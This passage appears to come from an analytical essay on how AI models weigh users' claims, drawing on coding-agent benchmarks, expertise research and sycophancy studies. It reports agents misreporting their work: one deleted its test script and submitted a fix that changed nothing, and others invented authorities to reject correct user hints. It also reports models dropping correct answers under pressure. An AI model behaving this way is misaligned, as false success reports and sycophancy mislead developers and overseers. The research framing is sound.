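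*SWE-JOURNEY* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, includes helpful users as well as misleading ones. It tested 13 models on 30 long programming tasks, with another model playing the user. The "new developer" can read code but doesn't know the project, and may start out confidently wrong before changing course. The "software architect" knows the project, agrees on a plan before work begins and tests the results systematically. The models' finished work passed 35.6 percent of the tests for the requested features when the user was the new developer and 78.5 percent when it was the architect. Conversations with either user lasted about 26 turns.

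Deng and colleagues also gave eleven of the models all the requirements at once, with no conversation. Each model did worse than it had with the architect but better than it had with the new developer. Evidently, an agent can do worse when it talks to a confident newcomer than when it reads a complete set of instructions, though few real users could write instructions that complete.

False claims may not explain the whole 43-point gap, because the two characters also differ in how they give instructions, how their goals develop and how carefully they check. Deng and colleagues say their results can't separate these effects. The benchmark also can't show how often real newcomers are wrong, because the simulated users' reliability was part of its design.

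Deng and colleagues sorted real SWE-chat users by apparent expertise to design their characters. Half of the 2,292 cases fell into the new-developer group and about a quarter into the architect group, which suggests that newcomers are common. Users' "own code" may often be code that somebody else wrote and that they are still learning.

### Comparing the developer with the agent

Knowing how often developers are right would not be enough to settle a disagreement, because the agent makes mistakes too. Suppose a developer and an agent blame different functions for a bug, and one of them is right. If their errors are independent, the odds that it is the developer are

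developer's odds of being right / agent's odds of being right

A developer who is right 70 percent of the time has odds of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, of being right. If she disagrees with an agent that is right 90 percent of the time, she has about a 21 percent chance of being the one who is right. With her own accuracy unchanged, that chance is 50 percent if the agent is also right 70 percent of the time, and 78 percent if it is right 40 percent of the time.

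Measured error rates for agents vary about this much. In SWE-Journey, a language model judged how often each agent failed to identify which part of the code the user wanted changed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 29 percent of turns, Claude Opus 5 on 31 percent, and the weakest model, a mid-sized Qwen, on 62 percent. These figures can't go straight into the formula, because many of the simulated users were vague and a turn isn't the same as a disputed claim. But the variation suggests that a single rule for how far agents should trust developers won't work.

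The same judge looked for stubbornness, meaning turns in which an agent became more confident in a wrong direction, for instance by inventing a technical authority to reject a user's correct hint. Stubbornness was most common in the agents with the least reason to overrule their users, occurring in 23 percent of the weakest model's turns and 6 percent of Claude Opus 5's.

Agents are also unreliable about their own work. The 23 percent of episodes that Tang and colleagues label as misreporting come to roughly one such episode for every six sessions. An agent announced that a feature, an upload or a set of tests had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed that it hadn't. A team at the AI research organisation Transluce, cited by Baumann and colleagues, found agents overselling their success in only 1.8 percent of SWE-chat sessions. The definitions probably explain much of the difference,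 since an agent can misreport its work through carelessness without overselling it.

*MIRAGE-Bench* tested a related failure by showing models test output that still contained errors and having them decide what to do next. The models with complete results wrongly treated the job as finished, or otherwise stopped making progress, in 19 to 40 percent of cases. One agent was fixing a fault that filled some rows of a table with zeros. Its edit left the output unchanged, but it took the rows that weren't all zeros as a sign of success, deleted its test script and submitted the fix.

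When a developer writes "it's still broken" after an agent has written "fixed", the developer is usually the better source, because she is reporting what she saw and the agent may only be assuming that its change worked. If the agent ran the relevant test and it passed, the two are closer to equally reliable, and running the test again would often show which is right.

Tang and colleagues found that agents corrected themselves in only 3 percent of the episodes with a visible resolution, while 91 percent required a developer's objection. The method made a low rate of self-correction almost inevitable, because it counted an episode only if a developer objected. It therefore excluded cases where an agent caught its own mistake before anyone complained.

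Tang and colleagues found that episodes per user turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026. The share involving misdiagnoses or faulty code shrank, while the share involving violated instructions or misreported work grew. Agents therefore seem to be improving faster at understanding code than at describing what they have done to it. An agent tuned in early 2025 to accept developers' theories about bugs might now accept too many of them, even if developers are as accurate as they were then.

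## Telling experts from novices and choosing the comparison group

Error rates describe groups, and every user belongs to many groups. Suppose a nurse tells a model that her rash is shingles. She is a patient naming her own condition, a nurse, a person with a rash, and someone who has had shingles before. The figures in this table are invented, but real ones would vary similarly.

| Comparison group | Claims checked | Share right |
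|---|---|---|
| Patients who name their own condition | 20,000 | 55% |
| People who say their rash is shingles | 2,000 | 60% |
| People who have had shingles and say it is back | 150 | 70% |
| Nurses who name their own condition | 400 | 80% |
| Nurses who say their rash is shingles | 8 | 88% |
| Nurses who have had shingles and say it is back | 1 | 100% |

Statisticians call a comparison group a reference class, and the difficulty of choosing one is called the reference class problem. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem affects every major interpretation of probability, including those that don't define it as a frequency. On his view, the probability that the nurse is right is always conditional on some description of her, such as that she is a nurse or that she is a nurse with a rash. Even if this settles what the probabilities mean, the model still has to decide which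 one to use.

Hans Reichenbach, who wrote about the problem in the 1940s, recommended using the narrowest group with reliable statistics. The two narrowest groups here are too small for that, since one has eight members and the other has one. Seven of the eight nurses were right, but eight people who are each right only 60 percent of the time would do at least that well about one time in nine. The broad groups have plenty of data, but most of it comes from people who aren't nurses.

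### Borrowing from the larger group

Partial pooling is a compromise that averages the two rates and gives the narrow group more weight as its sample grows:

estimate = (n × narrow rate + k × broad rate) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of checked claims in the narrow group, and k is the number of claims the broad rate counts for. If k were the broad group's actual size, the 2,000 people with rashes would far outweigh the eight nurses. With k at 20, the estimate for the nurse is (7 + 12)/28, or 68 percent. If the company had checked 80 nurses and found the same success rate, the estimate would be 82 percent, and with 800 it would be 87 percent.

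The right value of k depends on how much such groups differ. In the standard version, k = b(1 − b)/s² − 1, where b is the broad rate and s is the standard deviation of the groups' true rates, roughly how far a typical group lies from the average. If occupations typically differ from the average by 5 percentage points in how well they recognise shingles, k is 95 and the estimate for the nurse is 62 percent. If they differ by 20 points, k is 5 and the estimate is 77 percent.

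Pooling solves the problem of small samples, but it requires choosing which broad group to borrow from. The eight nurses belong both to the people who say they have shingles, who are right 60 percent of the time, and to the nurses who diagnose themselves, who are right 80 percent of the time. Pooling with the first group gives an estimate of 68 percent, and pooling with the second gives 82. A statistical model can estimate the effects of occupation and condition together, but somebody still has to choose which characteristics to include. Some obvious candidates are useless. Among the women buying antifungals, for example, those with an earlier diagnosis of yeast infection were no better at recognising one.

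### Where experience makes people accurate

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) concluded that competence depends on the task as well as on the expert's knowledge, skills, strategies and psychological traits. Shanteau tried to explain why one group of researchers kept finding that experts make flawed decisions while another kept finding them superior to novices in nearly every way. The first group had mostly studied experts who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and the second had studied fields such as physics, where the subject matter is stable.

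The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started with opposing views of expert intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well, even though the results showed that his assessments were almost worthless. They expected to disagree, but their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, gives two conditions they agreed on for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with good feedback.

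Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition. The experts Philip Tetlock followed for years were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed good at predicting which patients would get typhoid. He felt their tongues to confirm his hunches and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

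Shanteau found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and personnel selectors. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. For example, an auditor may be very good at checking what customers owe and much worse at spotting fraud. A nurse in a dermatology clinic sees many rashes and usually learns what they were, while an operating theatre nurse may not have seen shingles since her training. The model would learn more by asking a nurse whether she often sees shingles at work than by asking how long she has been a nurse.

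The two conditions also explain some of the error rates in law and software. An employee who loses a job once or twice in a lifetime, and never hears how a court would have ruled, has little chance to learn employment law from experience. A developer who runs her program finds out in seconds whether it crashes, but may wait years to learn that a design was a mistake. The conditions apply only to judgments people make from experience, so someone who has just read the relevant statute may be right without any practice.

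### Experts and novices on the same test

*Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) found that passport officers, who compare faces with photographs for a living, were about as accurate overall as students at matching pairs of photographs. White and colleagues had expected the officers to do better. In another test, at the Sydney passport office, 30 officers checked students who came to their desks against photographs a few days old, and accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed somebody else. On a standard face-matching test, the officers scored 79.2 percent and the general population 81.3 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.

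The officers had spent more than eight years in the job on average, but length of service didn't predict accuracy in any of the tests. White and colleagues point out that officers rarely find out whether they were right, and Kahneman and Klein would expect this lack of feedback to matter. A few officers still got everything right, while others scored below 70 percent on tests where guessing would score 50.

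A follow-up study, *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), found real experts working for the same employer. Participants had to find a face among eight candidates that software had picked from passport records, or say that it wasn't there. Ordinary passport staff again did no better than untrained people, but specialist examiners, who handle suspected fraud, did better by 20 percentage points. There were only seven specialists, and the passport office had both selected and trained them, so the study can't show whether selection or training made the difference. Even so, "passport officer" is too broad a comparison group, because it would combine these specialists with staff who do no better than untrained people.

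Fingerprint examiners have a skill that novices lack, but it is narrow. In *The Nature of Expertise in Fingerprint Matching*, Thompson and Tangen (2014) tested 13 examiners and 30 students on pairs of prints obscured by so much visual noise that other examiners doubted anyone could match them. The examiners were right 87.2 percent of the time and the students 71.9 percent. But both groups performed at about chance when they had to remember prints over a longer period.

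Results elsewhere are mixed. *The Power of Heuristics in Predicting Fracture Nonunion* asked clinicians to predict which broken bones would fail to heal, and found that their predictions did not improve significantly with years of experience. When clinicians changed their predictions after seeing more information, the changes hurt as often as they helped. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* compares how closely people's judgments correlate with the facts in different fields. In education, the correlation was 0.57 for experts and 0.33 for students, but in business it was 0.36 for experts and 0.63 for students. Each figure comes from two to six sets of results, so the business students' lead may not mean much. Still, it would be rash to assume that a professional is always the better judge.

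### What confidence is worth

A model that can't tell how much experience users have shouldn't rely on how sure they sound instead. Kahneman and Klein warn against this because people can't tell a skilled intuition from a bad guess by how right it feels. Confidence often reflects how consistent the available information is, even if that information is weak. In a 1973 study by Paul Slovic, described in *Partial review / thoughts / summaries of "Psychology of Intelligence Analysis"* on the forum LessWrong, eight horse-racing handicappers made predictions with increasing amounts of information. All eight became more confident as they got more information, but only two became more accurate, and three became less accurate.

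The Dunning-Kruger effect is a popular explanation for misplaced confidence. In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that the people who scored worst on tests of logic and grammar greatly overestimated how well they had done, while the best scorers slightly underestimated themselves. They argued that doing good work and recognising it take the same skills, so incompetent people can't see their own mistakes.

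The pattern is easy to reproduce, but it doesn't require that explanation. Suppose nobody has any insight into their own performance, and everyone guesses a score of 65. People who scored 30 will overestimate themselves by 35 points, and people who scored 90 will underestimate themselves by 25. The graph would look like Kruger and Dunning's, even though the worst performers have no less insight than the best. Regression to the mean exaggerates the pattern, because some people land in the bottom group through bad luck and had good reason to expect a higher score. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, emphasise that the scale is bounded, so someone at the very bottom can only err by guessing too high.

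*Skill and self-knowledge* removed part of the problem by measuring skill on one set of trials and errors of self-estimation on another. Less skilled people still overestimated themselves more, but differences in self-insight contributed almost nothing to the effect. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) explains the effect more simply, proposing that people are overconfident about hard tasks and that the same task is harder for people with less ability. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* defends the original theory, arguing that two of Kruger and Dunning's own experiments, and later work, count against the statistical explanation.

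A model can use a person's certainty as evidence without settling who is right about this, given an estimate of how much more often people sound certain when they are right than when they are wrong. This is another likelihood ratio. Suppose people sound certain about 60 percent of their true claims and 50 percent of their false ones. The ratio is 1.2, so certainty would raise a 60 percent chance of being right only to 64 percent. If they sounded certain about 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones, the ratio would be 4, and the chance would rise to 86 percent. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) observes that confidence is most likely to diverge from performance where independent feedback is weak. A company should therefore expect the lower ratio for tenants and perhaps something closer to the higher one for developers who have just run their code.

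### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Philosophers have asked what evidence, besides confidence, a layperson can reasonably use to judge expertise. In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman imagines a novice who must choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use. A model has some of this evidence when it weighs what a user says.

| Kind of evidence | What a model usually has |
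|---|---|
| The arguments each expert gives | Whatever reasons the user offers, many of which it can check |
| Agreement from other experts | Published opinion, from training or a search |
| Other experts' appraisals, including credentials | Usually only the user's word for them |
| Interests and biases | Hints in the request |
| Past track record | Anything the user has already got right or wrong in the conversation |

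Goldman thinks arguments are hard for a novice to use directly, because they rest on premises only experts can assess. A novice can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none. Trusting the better debater is risky even in a live debate, since a polished speaker may just have been coached well. It is riskier in a chat, where a user can paste in a fluent argument that another model wrote. But a model often understands the premises, so it can judge the argument itself and needs to rely less on how well the user argues.

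Agreement between experts adds weight only if their opinions are at least partly independent. If the nurse says her sister, also a nurse, agrees about the shingles, the sister's opinion helps if she looked at the rash and might have disagreed, but adds nothing if she would have accepted any diagnosis. Goldman proves this for a follower who is equally likely to repeat the leader's opinion whether it is true or false. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind the argument isn't true in general and that the proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The sister might, for instance, follow the nurse only because she has often seen the nurse be right, and then her trust would be evidence that the nurse is reliable.

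Interests can distort sincere opinions as well as produce lies. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. A tenant who is behind on rent has an interest in believing that winter evictions are illegal, and a model can take this into account without treating him as a liar.

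A track record may be the best evidence of expertise, but a novice seems unable to judge one without already knowing the answers. Goldman's solution is that some questions become easier to answer with time. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, when a developer says that a bug is in line 412, the model may be unable to tell at first whether she is right. If she changes that line and the test passes, her claim is much easier to judge, and it is unlikely to have been a lucky guess.

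*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether assessing rival experts will reliably lead novices to better-justified beliefs, and describes novices' attempts to settle the question themselves as hopeless. A model is often in a better position than a novice. If it has more information about shingles than the nurse does, it can compare her statements with its own knowledge, as one expert might when assessing another. But it may rate her as less reliable for a correct statement that its knowledge doesn't cover.

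### Credentials that anyone can type

Goldman treats a credential as evidence because other experts awarded it after checking what the holder knew. A user who types "I'm a nurse" gives the model no proof of such a check, so the statement's value as evidence depends on how many people make it falsely.

Suppose 3 percent of the people who ask about rashes are nurses, and all of them say so. If one in 200 of the others falsely claims to be a nurse, 86 percent of the people who make the claim are telling the truth. Now suppose people learn that the claim gets them franker answers, and the share of the others who make it rises to one in 20. Only 38 percent of self-described nurses are now telling the truth. If real nurses are right about their rashes 85 percent of the time and everyone else 60 percent, the success rate of self-described nurses falls from about 82 to 70 percent, although real nurses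 know as much as before.

Goldman mentions a similar problem in court, where an expert witness's manner is an especially poor guide to expertise because lawyers pay well for witnesses who seem convincing. A hospital that gives its staff an AI assistant could avoid false credentials by confirming their jobs when they log in.

A genuine credential does not guarantee better performance. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler count reproducible superior performance as part of expertise, but they note that some researchers instead rely on peers to nominate experts, based for example on credentials or reputation. The passport officers had the job title and the training but did no better than students.

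A model can get around part of the problem by asking what the user has seen. Shingles, for example, usually causes blisters in a band on one side of the body. If a user who says she is a nurse describes that pattern, her description supports the diagnosis whether or not she is a nurse. Someone could copy the description from a website, but a person who wants to know what is wrong with her has little reason to.

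### People who object and people who assume

The right comparison group also depends on how a claim comes up. A tenant may mention in passing that winter evictions are illegal, or he may say so only after the model has told him they are legal. Tenants who disagree with the model are not a random sample of all tenants.

Suppose 1,000 tenants each answer a yes-or-no question about housing law, and 800 of them are right. A model answers the same question correctly 90 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent of theirs. It will contradict 80 tenants who are right and 180 who are wrong. If all 260 object, only about 31 percent of the objections will be correct, even though 80 percent of all the tenants were right.

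Not everyone objects. In Cynthia and colleagues' study, developers replied to only about 7 percent of the agents' unresolved comments. If tenants who are right object 60 percent of the time, perhaps because they have the statute to hand, and tenants who are wrong object 30 percent of the time, 47 percent of objections will be correct. If the rates are reversed, because mistaken people are more stubborn, the figure drops to 18 percent. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives some reason to worry about this second possibility, since it found that an illusion of competence can make it harder for people to rely on an AI system appropriately.

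Nobody appears to have measured separately how often users are right when they object and when they assume something in passing, so a company would have to check samples of both. Applying the 80 percent rate for passing remarks to objections would make the model give in far too often, while applying the 31 percent rate for objections to every remark would make it doubt hundreds of tenants who were right.

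Tenants who mention the winter rule in passing are also a selected group. A tenant who doubts the rule will probably ask whether it exists, so those who state it as background are mostly people who never thought to question it. When such a remark contradicts what the model believes, the 80 percent no longer applies, because the tenant is now one of the same 260. But he hasn't yet seen the model's answer. Someone who has read that answer and its reasons, and still disagrees, may know about a local law that the model missed, and the model can ask him which law he means.

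## How current models weigh claims by source

A company may know how often patients, tenants and developers are right without knowing how much weight its model gives their claims. Researchers usually study this weight by asking a model a question, adding a sentence in which someone gives an answer, and varying how that person is described. Models respond strongly to how the source is described, but few experiments can show whether a source deserves the weight it gets.

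### The same wrong answer from different sources

Shapira and colleagues took multiple-choice questions that GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 could already answer correctly. They added to each question a sentence backing the wrong option that another model found most plausible. Depending on the version, they presented this answer as the user's own belief or as coming from a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources, or a lookup tool that the model itself called.

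Every kind of source drew the models towards the wrong answer, credible outside sources far more often than the user, and the user more often than the friend. When the user and a professor backed different wrong answers in the same prompt, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the professor. This fits the earlier finding that models follow a user's wrong answer about as often when only a private grader will see the reply as when the user will. Shapira and colleagues confirmed that the models understood who would read the reply, using comprehension questions and a points game in which the best move depended on whether the user would receive it.

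Most models gave a user's report of a tool's answer nearly as much weight as the answer from the tool itself. They were therefore sensitive to the type of claim, since they gave more weight to a tool result relayed by a user than to a user's opinion. That is reasonable, although people can misread a result.

Models also seem to trust human experts more than other models. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions and told them how friends, experts or other language models had answered. When told that nine experts had all given the same wrong answer to a reading-comprehension question, the models agreed 36.5 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent when the answer came from nine language models. Friends had about the same influence as language models. The prompt included the passage containing the answer, so the models could have checked it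 themselves.

In a second experiment, one human and one language model disagreed. Models rarely changed their original answer, but when they did, they moved towards a human expert 81 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the question set. If the human was a friend, they moved towards the friend only 28 to 40 percent of the time.

*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) used four levels of expertise instead of a single expert label. It tested 11 open models on questions in mathematics, law and medicine, adding a line such as "A board-certified physician thinks the answer is B". Suggestions attributed to higher-ranked people generally had more influence. A small DeepSeek reasoning model answered 54.3 percent of one set of medical questions correctly without a suggestion. Wrong suggestions attributed to a physician lowered its accuracy by 35.6 percentage points, compared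 with 1.9 points for those attributed to a first-year medical student. The physician's wrong suggestions also made the model more confident overall.

The student's correct suggestions lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 12.7 points, according to the paper's table of results, although its text describes the effect as near zero. They also lowered the accuracy of two of Google's Gemma models, by 8 and 9 points. These models apparently treated a student's support for an answer as a reason to doubt it, as Olsson's hearers do with an anti-reliable speaker, though medical students are surely more reliable than that.

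Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as easy to sway as others. Their method can't establish this, because they measured the probabilities of the answer letters without letting any model write out its reasoning. Some models also scored close to chance on the mathematics questions, where one got 22 percent right with five options.

### Stated accuracy and small qualifications

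If models treat a claim as evidence, they should follow it more often when they know the source is more accurate. Shapira and colleagues told models that a source had been right 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time, and models adopted its wrong answer more often as the stated accuracy rose.

Even a source that is right only 20 percent of the time should get some weight on questions like these. With ten options and evenly spread errors, the formula for several possible answers gives likelihood ratios of 2.25, 9 and 81 for the three levels of accuracy. The models moved in the right direction, but the experiment doesn't show whether they moved by the right amount.

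Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, varied the description of a source using words instead of numbers. A model answered a yes-or-no question from a supplied excerpt and was then told that another assistant, specialised in the field, disagreed. The table shows how often the model reversed its answer, and the change in that rate, in percentage points, when the description also warned that the expert might be wrong or mentioned a track record.

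| Model | Reversals for an expert | Change with "may be wrong" | Change with a track record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.6% | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8.0% | −4.0 | +4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.8% | −6.4 | +1.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.4% | −5.2 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.6% | −0.2 | +4.4 |

All five models moved in the expected direction both times, though only two of the increases for a track record were statistically significant. The sizes of these changes are harder to defend. Saying that an expert may be wrong adds almost no information, since that is true of every expert, yet it cut Claude Sonnet 4's reversals by more than four fifths. Mentioning a track record should be much better evidence, but it added one percentage point. Claude Sonnet 4 may have read "may be wrong" as a hint that this expert was wrong, as a person might. A user who politely adds "but I could be mistaken"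 may therefore lose more influence than the words justify.

### Separating influence from firmness

Counting changed answers doesn't reliably show how much weight a model gives a user's claim. A model that keeps its answer may have given the claim little weight, or it may have given it a lot of weight but been too confident in its original answer to change it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) uses three measures to separate these two cases.

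The gap is how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one, measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The push is how much the suggestion reduces that gap. A flip occurs when the suggested option becomes the model's answer:

gap = ln(probability of own answer / probability of suggested answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

Suppose a model gives option C a probability of 60 percent and option B 20 percent, so the log-odds of C over B are ln 3, or 1.10. The user says "I think the answer is B", and the probabilities change to 35 percent for C and 45 percent for B. The log-odds are now ln(0.35/0.45), or −0.25. They have shifted by 1.35 toward B, and the model's answer has changed from C to B.

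A more confident model starts with 96 percent on C and 2 percent on B, a log-odds gap of 3.87. The user's claim reduces the gap by the same 1.35, which leaves C about 12 times as likely as B, so the answer doesn't change. This model appears immune to sycophancy if we count only changed answers, even though the user's claim had exactly as much weight as it did in the less confident model.

A push of 1.35 means that the suggestion multiplied the odds of B against C by about 3.9 (e^1.35). In terms of Bayes' rule, this is the likelihood ratio the model in effect assigned to the user's claim.

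Yao and colleagues applied these measures to 13 versions of open models from five families, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each family included a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and at least one version that had been through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. After post-training, the typical lead of a model's answer over its second choice was 2 to 20 times as large. Accuracy rose much less, by a few points on three of the four question sets. Post-trained models therefore often changed their answers less than their base models did, even though they were no harder to push towards a different answer.

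Base models ranked sources before any post-training. The researchers chose ten comparisons, such as a professor against a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and checked whether each post-trained model ranked the pair the same way as its base model. The rankings matched in 196 of 200 cases. This suggests that models learn much of which sources to believe from ordinary text, before anyone trains them to please users.

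Models learn to treat insistence oddly. A professor or stranger who "insisted" on an answer moved them less than one who "said" it, which fits Hume's view that excessive insistence counts against a witness. But a user who insisted moved them more than a user who only thought the answer might be right, and more than the professor did, even though insistence is no better as evidence when it comes from the user.

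Much of the effect didn't depend on trust. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. Compared with that sentence, a professor's or user's opinion multiplied the odds by about 2.7 in the base models. Post-training raised this factor to between roughly 7 and 55 in three families, while it stayed about the same in the Llama family.

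No suggestion made any of the 13 models less likely to choose the suggested option, even when it came from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". If such a stranger is right 5 percent of the time on questions with four options, the likelihood ratio is about 0.16, so the suggestion should make that option less likely. The base models gave the stranger's opinion roughly the same weight as a bare mention of the option. Post-training reduced that weight slightly in these models, but much more in Qwen models with 14 billion parameters or more. Larger models also gave professors more weight relative to users.

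### When the user objects

Models behaved differently in conversation. After a model had answered correctly, Yao and colleagues replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which offers neither a reason nor another answer. Base models mostly kept their answers. Post-trained models gave up more than half of their low-confidence answers and between 6 and 52 percent of the fifth they were most confident in.

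Most of the models gave up even their firmest answers once the user named an alternative. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", the OLMo-2 models changed all of their firmest answers, and the post-trained Mistral and Llama models changed nearly all of theirs. The same sentence had changed only a few percent of such answers when it came before the question. Qwen2.5 was an exception, changing about a quarter of its firmest answers and nearly all of its loosest.

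Yao and colleagues say that a model that switches answers regardless of how firmly it held them is complying instead of updating on evidence. That seems right, because a claim that changes a doubtful answer should usually not change a nearly certain one. But base models weren't always better. The Llama base model switched on about half its answers regardless of how firmly it held them, and Yao and colleagues had to leave out the OLMo-2 base model because it stopped replying with a letter.

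Models already gave way to bare objections after supervised fine-tuning, the stage where Yang and colleagues also found most of the sycophancy they measured. Later preference training strengthened this tendency in one model family and weakened it in another. These results come from two-turn conversations with small models that answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. Yao and colleagues repeated only part of the work on models of up to 72 billion parameters, and a current assistant that reasons before replying may behave differently.

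### When changing an answer costs accuracy

A model that gives way sometimes corrects a mistake. Tang and Lin work out how often it has to do so to come out ahead. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and, when someone disagrees, changes a tenth of its correct answers. It loses nine, so it must also change nine of its ten wrong answers to break even. In general, if a is the share of answers that were correct at first, changing answers raises accuracy only if

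rate of changing wrong answers / rate of changing correct answers > a/(1 − a)

The ratio has to exceed 9 at 90 percent accuracy and 2.3 at 70 percent. A more accurate model must therefore be better at recognising its own mistakes for deferring to be worthwhile.

Tang and Lin tested five models on 1,989 questions about medical abstracts, scientific claims and contracts. When an assistant labelled as an expert disagreed with the models without giving reasons, the accuracy of all five fell, by between 1.9 and 16.1 percentage points. All five changed wrong answers more readily than correct ones, but the difference was not large enough to prevent this loss. Among four newer models tested on a smaller set of questions, the difference was large enough only for Claude Opus 4.8, which hardly ever changed an answer.

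The expert label accounted for only some of the correct answers that models abandoned. GPT-4o mini abandoned 10 percent of its correct answers when an anonymous assistant disagreed and 16.9 percent when the assistant was labeled a specialist. Claude Sonnet 4 also changed more answers for the specialist, but its accuracy was about the same as with anonymous disagreement. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed fewer answers for the specialist and became slightly more accurate. When both sources gave the same two-sentence argument, the label still increased reversals by 4 to 6 percentage points in three models and by an average of 2 points in the four newer ones.

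The assistant in this experiment always contradicted the model, so it was right only when the model was wrong. If the model starts at 90 percent accuracy, this "expert" is right one time in ten. Real experts usually agree with correct answers, which makes their disagreement more informative. The study therefore shows that a label can make models abandon correct answers, but not that deferring to real specialists would lower accuracy.

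### Less sycophancy, less learning

Shapira and colleagues suspected that a model that resists users might resist everyone. To test this, they added questions the models had answered incorrectly, and had either the user or a credible source suggest the correct answer, so that half of all suggestions were right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time and the credible source's 27 percent. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78 and 98 percent.

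Opus 5 would score much better than Sonnet 5 on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also followed professors, textbooks and tools about a quarter as often, including when they were right. A model that discriminated well would rarely follow unsupported users and usually follow reliable sources, and neither model comes close to this. These averages combine right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show which model gave more correct answers.

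Opus 5 might have started with larger gaps, which would make its answers harder for any source to change. Shapira and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each model with itself, with and without instructions to resist the user's opinion. The instructions mentioned only users, but they also made models less likely to follow credible sources. The declines in deference to users and to credible sources had a correlation of 0.87 across the frontier models.

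The researchers then looked for a shared cause inside two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, they collected 512 cases in which it had given way to a user. They then estimated, for each of the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), how much less likely those replies would become if that weight were set to zero. Of the several billion weights, they excluded those that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, and set to zero the 1,000 remaining weights with the largest estimated effect.

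Removing the chosen weights reduced how often the models gave way on new questions with the same kinds of user statements, from 57.4 to 37.5 percent for Llama and from 51.3 to 29.4 percent for Qwen. Removing the same number of similar weights at random had almost no effect, and general abilities stayed largely intact. But both models also responded less to reliable sources, although no such source had appeared in the cases used to choose the weights. When Llama was wrong and a reliable source gave the right answer, its shift towards that answer fell from 6.1 to 2.9 on the log-odds scale. Its shift towards a reliable source's wrong answer fell less, from 6.5 to 3.9.

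When the researchers chose the weights again using only cases with reliable sources, about a third of the original 1,000 were selected again. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples reproduced 70 to 85 percent of them. Sycophancy and useful updating therefore rely on some of the same weights in these models, but the overlap appears to be only partial, so training may be able to separate them. The small Llama model that Ma and colleagues trained to resist pushback had shown the same trade-off in its behaviour.

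Shapira and colleagues interpret sycophancy as a general tendency to give users too much weight when updating, but one of their results doesn't fit this well. When users expressed a wish, as in "I'd be pleased if you said B", Llama deferred about as often as it did to beliefs and doubts, and Qwen deferred more often, 73.6 percent of the time. Since a wish is no evidence about a fact, something besides weighing evidence is involved, at least in these small models. They may treat any option the user singles out as more likely, or they may be trying to do what the user wants.

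### How expressed confidence follows the user

A model can also defer by keeping its answer but sounding less sure of it. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures this in ordinary prose, whereas Atwell and colleagues ask models for explicit probabilities.

Botas and colleagues started with 349 statements about subjects such as nutrition, history and politics. For each statement, they generated about 32 realistic messages from users who ranged from sceptics to believers, and removed any that introduced new evidence. Two language models then read each message and each reply, and estimated how likely its author seemed to think the statement was to be true. They expressed this as the price the author would pay for a ticket worth one dollar if the statement were true. Their estimates for replies correlated at 0.77 with those of human readers.

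The Pander Score is the slope of the model's expressed log-odds against the user's, multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means the user's view makes no difference, and a score of 20 means the model's log-odds move a fifth as far as the user's. Suppose a model expresses 30 percent confidence in a statement when the user seems 20 percent sure of it. If the user seemed 80 percent sure instead, the model would express 43 percent confidence with a score of 20, and 75 percent with a score of 70.

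The table gives the scores of six flagship models from August 2026. In conversation, users mostly wanted an answer. In the other condition, they gave the model a task that assumed the statement was true, such as writing a health notice.

| Model | Conversation | Task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
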